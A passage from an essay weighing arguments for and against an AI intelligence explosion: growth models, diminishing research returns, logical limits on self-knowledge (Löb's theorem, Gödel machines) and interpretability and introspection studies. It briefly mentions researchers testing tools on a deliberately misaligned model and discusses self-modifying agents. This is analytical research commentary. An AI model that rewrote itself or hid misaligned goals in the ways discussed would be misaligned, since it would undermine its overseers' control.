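Kurzweil replied to Allen in the same magazine, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes much of his reply. Allen and Greaves had objected that Kurzweil's "laws" will work until they don't. Kurzweil answers that the overall trend in computing has been smooth, even though individual research projects are unpredictable. He compares this to a gas, whose overall behaviour the laws of thermodynamics predict very well even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He adds that when one technology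 runs out, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, the pressure to find a replacement grows.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because nobody has derived Kurzweil's trend from anything more basic, the way physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the behaviour of its molecules. The trend is only an observation about the past, as Allen and Greaves objected.

Kurzweil's better argument is that there is less to understand in the brain than its size suggests. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, and he puts the brain's share of the genome at tens of millions of bytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and he estimates that a separate design for every circuit would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. The same patterns must therefore repeat on a huge scale, and he suggests that the cortex contains about a billion copies of a basic pattern-recognising mechanism.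 Experience adds a great deal of further information, but Kurzweil points out that an AI can learn from experience too.

The genome argument is a good answer to the claim that every circuit has its own design. It also supports the idea that a compact recipe is enough to build a mind, whether or not the builder understands everything the recipe produces. It doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand, because a short recipe can produce something very intricate. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people studied the game for centuries without exhausting it.

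If that is so, the complexity brake acts on the wrong thing. Cannon (2011) makes this reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that a singularity doesn't require understanding because scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves's bird example is a reasonable answer to him, since a scan of a brain may leave out how its parts change over time.

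But besides scanning, AI researchers could also train large neural networks, which is how they have since made most of their progress. Training produced weights that nobody would have known how to write. The researchers understood their training algorithms fairly well but the resulting models much less well. They did not have the scientifically deep theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought they would need, so that step of the 2011 argument now looks wrong.

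A weaker version of the argument survives. Improving a training method takes some kind of knowledge, even if not of how minds work, and each improvement might still be harder to find than the last. According to the blog post *Why AI may not foom*, Chalmers calls diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to his own proportionality thesis.

### Naam's square law

Naam quantifies this by analogy with computational chemistry in the original version of his post, which the essayist Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when the field began, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, a problem twice as large takes four times the work. If the difficulty of designing intelligence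 grows at that rate, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

That can't be right, because the AI is a better designer than the team, and the team managed to build the AI. If the team has an ability of 1 and the AI an ability of 2, the square law gives the AI's design a difficulty of 2², or 4. The team could handle a difficulty of 4, so the AI, with twice the ability, can handle 8 and design a mind with an ability of √8, about 2.83. That matches the gain of roughly 40% in the updated post on Naam's own site. The original 70% came from dividing by the square root of two instead of multiplying by it.

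Each successor's ability is twice the square root of its designer's:

I(next) = 2√I

The sequence runs 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, and converges on 4, because 2√4 is 4. Ability therefore levels off at four times that of the original team, even though no successor is weaker than its designer.

In a follow-up post that Gwern also quotes, Naam reports that a reader, Paul Baumbart, had put several versions of the model into a spreadsheet. Naam concludes that almost any non-linear rise in difficulty prevents a runaway. That is true in this model, but the ceiling depends heavily on how non-linear the rise is. If difficulty grows as ability to the power p, the series converges on 2 to the power of p/(p − 1). With p = 3 the ceiling is 2.83, with p = 2 it is 4, with p = 1.5 it is 8, and with p = 1.1 it is 2,048. In that last case, the tenth machine is already more than a hundred times as able as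 the team that started the series, which is past Chalmers's illustrative threshold for superintelligence even though there has been no runaway by Naam's criterion.

The simplest of Gwern's objections to the original post is that an AI can easily copy itself, so it can always "design" a successor that is 100% as intelligent. This refutes the 70% figure but doesn't affect the corrected series.

The next objection does affect it. Naam said his result falls short of escape velocity, and Gwern replies that nobody ever required escape velocity. Neither Good nor Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the term singularity, claimed that intelligence would increase forever. An increase that eventually stops can still be dangerous, depending on where it stops. A ceiling of 4 is hardly reassuring, since it is four times the ability of an entire research organisation.

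Gwern also points out that Naam holds the amount of computation fixed. Suppose the machine at the ceiling, with an ability of 4, gets four times as much computing power and can use all of it. It can then cope with a difficulty of 64 instead of 16, so it can design a machine of ability 8. To get from there to 16, the next machine needs eight times the original computing power, and the one after that needs sixteen times. Every doubling of ability therefore requires a doubling of hardware. That is affordable for some time but not indefinitely, so adding computing power raises the ceiling a long way without removing it.

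Naam suggests that the difficulty of boosting intelligence might rise exponentially, as it does for the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Gwern answers that such results usually concern finding a perfect answer in the worst case. People have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest. An AI designer would be happy with a very good design. Gwern's point is fair, but nobody knows whether very good designs for minds are as easy to find as very good routes.

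Finally, Gwern argues that diminishing returns have not stopped intelligence from mattering. A mouse has about 284 times as many neurons as a fly but is not obviously 284 times as clever, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. The returns to each extra neuron presumably fell, yet humans went to the moon. Cats design nothing, so somewhere between cats and humans a moderate increase in brainpower enormously increased the ability to invent. But this comparison, like Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person, covers only one stretch of the scale and may be a bad guide to the next.

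### A race between ability and difficulty

In Naam's series, each designer is somewhat better than the last, but its task is much harder. *Why AI may not foom* treats these two effects separately, describing each improvement by u, the factor by which it multiplies performance, and d, the intellectual work it takes. Suppose every improvement makes an AI 10% better at research. Even though improvements keep getting harder to find, the AI makes them faster and faster if each takes 5% more work than the last, but slower and slower if each takes 15% more.

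A more general version uses an equation. Let I be the AI's ability. Its research output grows as Iᵃ, so a measures how much greater ability helps with research. The work needed for a given percentage improvement grows as Iᵇ, so b measures how fast difficulty rises. Then

dI/dt = c · I^(1 + a − b)

where c sets the overall speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives an equation of this form from an economic theory of growth that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In that version the growing quantity is an AI's computational efficiency. Twice the efficiency means that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, although they achieve less than twice as much if they duplicate one another's work. Applying the equation to intelligence is a bigger leap, because there is no agreed scale for it.

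With c = 1 and a starting ability of 1, the results are as follows.

| a − b | I at t = 0.5 | I at t = 1 | I at t = 1.9 | I at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 400 | none (infinite at t = 2) |
| 0 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 6.69 | about 22,000 |
| −0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.80 | 36 |

Difficulty can rise at the same rate in all three rows. If b is 0.5 throughout, a is 1 in the top row, 0.5 in the middle row and 0 in the bottom row. The bottom row then describes a research team of fixed ability. The team makes progress forever, but its first doubling takes 0.83 units of time and the doubling from 36 to 72 takes about 5. So an explosion, steady exponential growth and a long slowdown are all possible even if improvements get harder to find, and only measurements of real AI research could show which row is closest.

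Walsh's objection concerns the value of a in this equation. If research skill grew only as the square root of general capability, a would be 0.5. Difficulty would then have to rise with b above 0.5 to prevent an explosion, and if b were 0.2, growth would still be explosive. If gains in general capability did nothing for research skill, a would be zero, and any rise in difficulty would make growth slower than exponential.

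Naam's square law also gives a different result in this equation. If reaching ability I takes I² units of work in total, and research output is proportional to ability, then a is 1, b is 2 and ability grows linearly. With c = 1, ability is 11 at t = 10, well past the ceiling of 4 in Naam's model. The results differ because Naam's model assumes that each designer has a fixed amount of effort and starts again from nothing, while in the equation later work builds on earlier work. Real research does build on earlier work, so the ceiling of 4 depends on an unrealistic assumption.

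The infinity in the top row shouldn't be taken literally either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses that each pass through the loop, from one AI to its better successor, takes time. If ability can rise only in steps of one time unit, the top row becomes 1, 2, 4.8, 15, 76 and 740. This is still faster than exponential growth, but ability could reach infinity in a finite time only if the steps shrank towards zero quickly enough, which the paper considers very unlikely. It expects growth to speed up until the loop can't get any shorter, continue as a fast exponential, and then flatten out. The limit might come from the hardware, the available training data or neural networks themselves, and it could be far below the best intelligence that physics allows.

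The table also shows that noisy early measurements could easily confuse the three abilities, which are 1.78, 1.65 and 1.56 at t = 0.5. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* goes further and argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

### Thorstad's case that difficulty wins

Thorstad gives the strongest argument that b will beat a. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The number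 of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, as Moore's law predicts, only because research effort rose about eighteenfold.

Thorstad argues that handing the research over to machines won't fix the shortage of easy discoveries. He grants that AI would cope better than people with large bodies of knowledge, but he thinks easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

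Thorstad is right about that, and it's a good reason to think b is above zero. But many people who expect an explosion agree, and he notes that some of them build falling research productivity into their models. His examples provide much less information about a, because a new drug or a better variety of wheat doesn't help researchers develop the next one. An AI that is better at research does help with the next round of research, which counteracts some of the growing difficulty.

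Moore's law also gives a rough value for b, at least for chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies it by about three million. If research effort had to rise eighteenfold over that time, b is about 0.2, and each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. An AI whose research output doubled with each doubling in transistors would easily exceed that requirement. Thorstad correctly warns that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many cycles. But small gains in ability compound too, so the warning is decisive only if ability grows too slowly to offset the decline.

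The same figures matter in Thorstad's dispute with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who models the growth of intelligence as research effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In his example, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He defends the assumption by imagining a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, roughly as in Moore's law. Thorstad correctly replies that effort was not constant, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

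The effort needed to double the transistor count rose eighteenfold, but the last doubling added over a million times as many transistors as the first, so the effort per added transistor fell steeply. Thorstad's conclusion therefore doesn't follow for transistors, and it depends on a separate argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

He does have evidence for this. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But the result depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one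 for intelligence. An intelligence explosion depends on how much more AI research a better machine gets done, which chess ratings don't measure on any scale.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks seems more threatening, particularly when combined with the fishing argument. Following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, he observes that if nine-tenths of an algorithm can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole algorithm can't run more than ten times as fast. Research might work the same way. Suppose that thinking and coding take up nine-tenths of an AI project and waiting for experiments takes up the rest. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast finishes projects about 9.2 times as fast. One that thinks 1,000 times as fast finishes them about 9.9 times as fast, a further gain of only 8%. If b is 0.2, difficulty rises by 58% over that same tenfold increase, so progress slows down. A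 fixed bottleneck pushes a towards zero as ability rises, so even a mild increase in difficulty eventually outweighs the gains in research speed.

The weak point is the assumption that the waiting time is fixed. A better researcher might design experiments that need less time, or learn more from each one, which would reduce the waiting as well as the thinking. Thorstad's physical bottlenecks look harder to avoid. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and he doubts that anyone could make all of this work thousands of times faster.

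Thorstad argues against growth through many orders of magnitude, but he allows that falling research productivity may not greatly hinder a "hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. AI research skill could rise a good deal within that distance, so a machine might face all of the obstacles he describes and still become much better at designing AI than the people who built it.

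## How far a system can understand itself

Unlike chipmakers, an AI that redesigns itself has the difficulty of studying something as complicated as itself. According to an old saying, if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, Emerson Pugh, and dated the remark to around 1938.

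Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, has a similar worry. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and people have access to their own source code, DNA, without understanding how it produces their intelligence. He says it is not obvious how far above human ability an AI would have to be to start overcoming the "complexity barrier" of self-understanding. (Allen and Greaves's complexity brake is a different idea, about research slowing down as knowledge accumulates.)

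Pugh's saying is stronger than the claim that there is a barrier, because a clever enough machine might get over a barrier. If Pugh was right, no mind can understand itself, however intelligent it is, because a cleverer mind is also more complicated. Yampolskiy also describes the reverse case, which he calls the Munchausen obstacle. Self-understanding might take exponentially more intelligence as a system grows, so an AI that fully understood itself at first could lose that understanding by improving.

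How far a system can understand itself depends on what counts as understanding. A system might hold a complete description of itself, predict everything it will do, or prove that a change to its design would be an improvement. Logicians have very different results about each of these.

### Holding a complete description

Yampolskiy argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves none for recording the outcome. Any extra memory it writes to becomes part of the system and needs modelling too, and so on forever. This sounds convincing, but a two-line program gets around the regress. When a computer runs this Python code, it prints exactly the same two lines:

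```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked %r. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The filled gap completes the first line of the output, and the rest of the template supplies the second. When the program runs, the \n becomes a line break and the %% becomes a single %. The program uses the template twice, once as instructions for what to print and once as text to copy into the gap, so the template doesn't have to contain a copy of itself.

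The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938, about when Pugh is supposed to have made his remark, that this trick always works. Take any computable procedure g that receives the text of a program p and some input x. By Kleene's recursion theorem there is a program e that applies g to its own text:

e(x) = g(e, x) for every input x.

For any procedure that takes a program as input, such as counting its lines, looking for mistakes in it or writing an edited version, some program carries out that procedure on itself.

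The theorem covers a program's text but not everything in the computer's memory while the program runs, and Yampolskiy's argument has some merit when applied to that memory. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so it can't store an exact record of its current state and have room for anything else. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) similarly observe in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside the world has to rely on models that fit inside the world. But an AI doesn't need a live record of its whole memory to study its design. It can examine a frozen copy of its weights and keep its notes elsewhere. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

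The recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain a complete description of itself without an infinite regress of descriptions within descriptions. It does not address Emerson Pugh's saying, which is about whether a mind can understand itself. A system can have its own description and still be far from understanding it, as humans are with their own DNA.

Yampolskiy also reports an argument that self-improvement can add very little complexity. The algorithmic complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Mahoney proved that, by this measure, the nth version in a self-improving series can gain only roughly log n bits. Anyone with the first version can get the millionth by running the series and stopping at number 1,000,000, which takes only 20 bits to write down. The result holds for a system that takes in nothing from outside, but it limits the length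 of a description, not skill. AlphaGo Zero's final network follows from a fairly short training program and a source of random numbers, so by this measure it could be hardly more complex than the untrained network, despite playing far better.

Yampolskiy's own sketch of an impossibility proof is less persuasive. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem but can rewrite itself into one that can. Yampolskiy argues that the rewriting was part of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it all along, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can learn to solve a problem they couldn't solve before. The practical question is how much a system can do in a given time, and a rewrite can change that.

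### Predicting one's own behaviour

Complete self-prediction runs into the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. One version of the proof uses Kleene's theorem:

1. Suppose a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program D that obtains its own text and asks H whether D will stop.
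3. If H answers that D will stop, D runs forever. If H answers that D will run forever, D stops.
4. H is wrong about D either way, so there is no such H.

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Yampolskiy's example is the property of being very intelligent, which would presumably be useful for a machine to check for in a proposed successor.

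These theorems rule out a perfect predictor that works on every program, but not one that is usually right, sometimes gives no answer, or handles only certain kinds of program. Yampolskiy accepts that Rice's theorem is no obstacle for programs designed with a specific goal in mind. A language model does a bounded amount of calculation for each word it produces, and its developers can cap the number of words, so they can guarantee that it will halt.

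He also argues that an agent can't predict what it will think without thinking it first. This may well be true of any complicated system, but an AI can let a copy of itself do the thinking. If the copy solves 70% of 10,000 randomly chosen test problems, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. Pugh wouldn't have called that understanding, but it is enough to compare two designs. The halting problem is no special reason to doubt *self*-improvement, because it limits human designers just as much, and they have made better models year after year without being able to predict everything those models do.

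### Proving that a rewrite is an improvement

The most ambitious kind of self-knowledge would let a machine change itself only when it is certain to benefit. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out a design for this, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs.
2. Its axioms describe its hardware, the rewards it should maximise, the cost of computation, whatever it knows about its surroundings, and its own initial code. As with the self-printing program, this involves no circularity.
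3. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now leads to more expected reward than leaving the code alone.
4. Once it has both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is better than leaving the code alone. If it left the code alone, it could keep searching for a better rewrite, so the proof must show that further searching isn't worth it. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources.

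A Gödel machine must ignore any rewrite of itself that it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a particular rewrite is useful could be one of them. A machine with limited time also has to pass over rewrites whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, since engineers routinely adopt unproved changes that worked when they tried them. Hardly any of the methods behind today's AI models came with a proof that they would help, and a Gödel machine would have had to wait for one before adopting them.

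Changes to the machine's own reasoning raise a deeper problem. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but thinks faster. It can't check all of the successor's proofs in advance. If it could, it would hardly need the successor. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. Because the two machines share axioms, it would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

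Löb's theorem, from 1955, stands in the way. Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and φ any statement:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement. A system that could prove all its own proofs reliable would have to prove that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. It would then also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

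*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this obstacle in agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. A machine can get around it by building a successor with weaker axioms, which it can prove sound. But that successor can only do the same for a still weaker one, so the axioms weaken with each generation, which makes this method a poor basis for an intelligence explosion.

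The theorem doesn't block every rewrite. A machine can prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as the old one without any general trust in its own reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine can't affirm the soundness of its reasoning even before it modifies itself. The theorem therefore gives it no reason to prefer its present self to a successor that reasons in the same way.

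Researchers have looked for kinds of reasoning that avoid the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent because of it, and constructs two that do not. Another option is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities. They sketch proofs that certain agents would not prefer to modify themselves, but one of these proofs relies on the agent's belief that its own decisions are good, an assumption they call unjustifiable. Their results also concern agents that stay as they are, rather than agents that change themselves in order to improve.

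Löb's theorem is a serious problem for anyone who wants self-improvement to be provably safe. A machine that accepts changes that are likely to be safe, without requiring proof, can proceed without solving this problem, as human designers do.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside particular neural networks. Their experiments can test Pugh's saying more directly than these theorems, none of which shows how hard that task is. Explanations should improve as the explainer becomes more capable, but they may get worse as the model under study gets larger. If the second effect is stronger, an AI will understand itself less well as it grows.

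Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, measured both effects at the AI company OpenAI. They used GPT-4, a very capable model for its time, to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller one from 2019. A neuron here is a unit that produces one number, its activation, for each word or part of a word that the model reads. For every neuron they went through three steps:

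1. GPT-4 received passages of text along with the neuron's activations, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. One might respond to similes, for example.
2. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on passages of text.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

According to OpenAI's summary of the study, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of one per cent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and human explanations were better than GPT-4's.

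*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university class notes on the study, reports that scores rose only slowly with a more capable explainer and "plummet" with larger subject models. The version of GPT-2 used in the study has 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-4 is thought to have about 1.75 trillion, yet GPT-4 mostly failed to explain a model less than a thousandth of its size. This evidence seems to support both Pugh and the Munchausen obstacle.

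However, another experiment in the same study suggests that much of the difficulty came from trying to explain individual neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so no short explanation fits them. The researchers also tested directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. Although the network was no simpler, the average score in layer 10 rose from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for these directions. The procedure picks out directions that are easy to explain, so this doesn't mean that all of the layer's activity is explainable.

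The scores also reflect a limited kind of understanding, because they measure only how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might be preparing the model to write a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. An explanation could predict the activations perfectly without showing which of these the neuron does, and someone trying to improve the design would want to know.

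### Whether larger models must be harder to explain

*FADE* (2025), which evaluates descriptions of a model's internal features, also found that more capable language models write better descriptions.

The size of the model being explained has a much less consistent effect. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used psychological experiments to measure how interpretable nine image models were, and found no effect of scale in either direction. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested a specially trained explainer on two language models, one with 9 billion weights and one with 27 billion. Scores followed a similar pattern across the layers of both models, dipping in the middle, but varied much more in the larger one. Performance did not collapse in the larger model, but the difference in size was only threefold, and GPT-4 is thought to be more than a thousand times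 larger than GPT-2.

One counterexample comes from models that people designed to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes two families of models, trained over a thousandfold range of computing power, with an added module that makes them work through human-understandable concepts. All four interpretability measures improved with scale. The module changed how fast capability grew with computing power by only a small, fixed amount. The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion weights, and its prediction error was close to what they had expected from the smaller models.

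These studies use different measures, so their results shouldn't be averaged, but they suggest that size alone doesn't determine how hard a model is to understand. Pugh was talking about brains, which were not designed to be easy to study. An AI that builds its successor could choose a design that is easier to study, if it accepts any resulting loss of capability.

### Models trained to explain themselves

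In the OpenAI study, one model explained another. A system might explain itself better than an outsider could, for instance because it already uses the same internal code. Li, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) by training several models to explain the same target, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

Li and colleagues used features that another tool had extracted from Llama's activity and labelled in words. During training, an explainer model received each feature as a list of numbers, inserted as if it were a word, and learned to produce the label. They then tested the explainer on features it hadn't seen, and another language model judged how well its descriptions matched the labels. They also tried it on Llama's raw activity, which has no labels, and scored those explanations by how well they predicted activations.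 Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | New features | Raw activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (previous version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (version that follows instructions) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (much larger relative) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (a different company's model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

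Llama explained itself better than Qwen explained it, by a very large margin on raw activity. It also did better than a related model with almost nine times as many weights. Even without training, Llama scored 43.3 on its own raw activity when the researchers took the best of five attempts, higher than either of the other models scored after training.

But closely related models did about as well, so the advantage seems to come from similarity rather than from being the same model. The 70-billion-weight model needs a translation layer because its internal lists of numbers are longer. When that layer started from random values, the model scored 63.9 on features and 12.6 on raw activity. Training the layer beforehand to line up the two models' activity raised the scores to those in the table. With a good enough translation layer, a less similar model might close the rest of the gap.

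Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how interference would affect Qwen's answers. In one task, the researchers replaced part of Qwen's internal activity on a sentence about Paris with its activity on one about Rome, and asked both models whether Qwen's answer would change and to what. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 64% of the time, and Llama's 54%. In the other task, they added a hint to a multiple-choice question and asked what Qwen would answer without it. Qwen scored 83% and Llama 58%.

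Before training, Qwen got only 5% and 9% on these tasks. On the hint task it predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for the answer to change in about half. So a model can have an advantage at explaining itself and still do it badly before training. The training also depends on correct answers from existing interpretability methods, which limits how much new insight it can provide.

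The training changes the model, so Llama was strictly speaking explaining an earlier version of itself. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) examined whether self-explanations keep up with such changes by training a model on explanations of an earlier version's behaviour. The model's explanations fitted its own new behaviour better than the old behaviour they described in training. A separate model trained to explain the first one's behaviour scored 78.5%, lower than the first model's score on itself. An AI that changes repeatedly would need its self-knowledge to keep up in this way.

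Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how researchers trained Claude, without labels, to turn its activations into readable text. An autoencoder learns to compress something and then reconstruct it, so the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the activations. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, agents with this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. But *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that the explanations can contain false claims and vary with the layer that researchers look at.

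### Introspection

All of these explainers needed special training or a feed of internal numbers. A model that could report its own internal states could understand itself much more easily. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for this ability with a technique called concept injection. The experimenter finds the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, adds it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. Models sometimes named the injected concept, which the paper calls a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness".

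*Latent Introspection* (2026) made the test harder by removing the injected pattern before asking the question. When the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the model detected 39.9% of injections, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, out of the roughly 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept perfectly.

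Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results demonstrate introspection. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to their input text. A model might therefore notice that something is odd without knowing that the cause is internal. They also re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did equally well. This objection is weaker against Li and colleagues' results, because Qwen predicted itself much better than Llama predicted Qwen from the same questions.

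The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence on how far a system can understand itself is mixed. In one experiment it describes, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements tracked its own internal probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

It isn't clear how much introspection would help with self-improvement. People can report what they are thinking about, but this has taught them very little about neurons. Detecting a concept injected into its activations gives a model some information about its current state, but a designer needs to know why one architecture or training method works better than another.

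### Agents that do interpretability research

An AI could also study a copy of itself from the outside, the way a human researcher would. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early agent of this kind, MAIA, which investigates neurons in image models. To study a neuron, MAIA generates or edits pictures, looks at how the neuron responds, and plans further experiments. For artificial neurons with known behaviour, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to human-written ones.

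Agents now do similar work on language models. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) chooses features to investigate on its own and refines its explanations over several rounds. Explaining circuits, groups of components that perform a task together, is harder. Software increasingly finds the circuits, but *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that people still do most of the explaining. It introduces the first benchmark for agents that try to explain circuits.

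These agents are difficult to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes one that designs its own experiments on circuits and whose conclusions appeared to agree with those of human experts. But an agent may have read the experts' published explanations during training, so its conclusions could come from memory rather than from its experiments. The paper proposes a measure that doesn't rely on human explanations, and presents it as only an initial step.

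The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that automated interpretability assumes manual analysis is the bottleneck. If so, enough agents should be able to clear it. Atkinson and Feucht think the hard parts are mainly conceptual, because nobody knows which units to explain or what form the explanations should take. The OpenAI study partly supports this. GPT-4 explained hundreds of thousands of neurons, mostly badly, and the scores in layer 10 improved a lot only when the researchers looked at directions instead, which was the idea of Leo Gao, one of the human authors.

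## Improving a design by trial and selection

People who can't explain how a network works can still improve it, by changing something and checking whether the result is better. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a working design and an evaluator to score it.
2. Propose a change.
3. Build the changed design and run the evaluator on it.
4. Keep the change if the score goes up, and discard it if not.
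5. Go back to step 2, starting from the best design so far.

Trial and selection can improve a design without anyone knowing why a change helped. A machine with a good enough evaluator could therefore improve its own design this way, even if Pugh was right that no mind can understand itself.

Trial and selection works much better when the evaluator gives credit for partial progress. Suppose a design has 20 on/off switches and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings is right. If the score is the number of correct switches, a search can flip one switch at a time, keep every flip that raises the score, and finish within 20 trials. With a pass-or-fail score, a correct flip doesn't raise the score until every switch is right, so the search needs about half a million guesses on average.

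Evolution works roughly by trial and selection. Random mutations supply the changes, and organisms with useful ones leave more descendants. This process involves no understanding, yet it produced the human brain. It took billions of years, however, and an AI developer would want a faster process.

Gradient descent, the method behind almost all neural network training, is a much faster relative. It doesn't try a change to see what happens. It uses calculus to work out, for every weight at once, which direction would reduce the error, and then moves each weight a little way in that direction:

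w(new) = w − η · dL/dw

Here L is the error and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If L = (w − 3)², η = 0.1 and the weight w starts at 0, then w moves to 0.6, 1.08 and 1.46, closing a fifth of the remaining distance to 3 with each step. The formula includes nothing about language, but training runs based on it have produced fluent chatbots.

Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change. Rewriting a function in a program isn't a smooth change, so there is no gradient to follow. Something has to suggest rewrites and test them, and language models now program well enough to suggest them.

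### Language models as a source of changes

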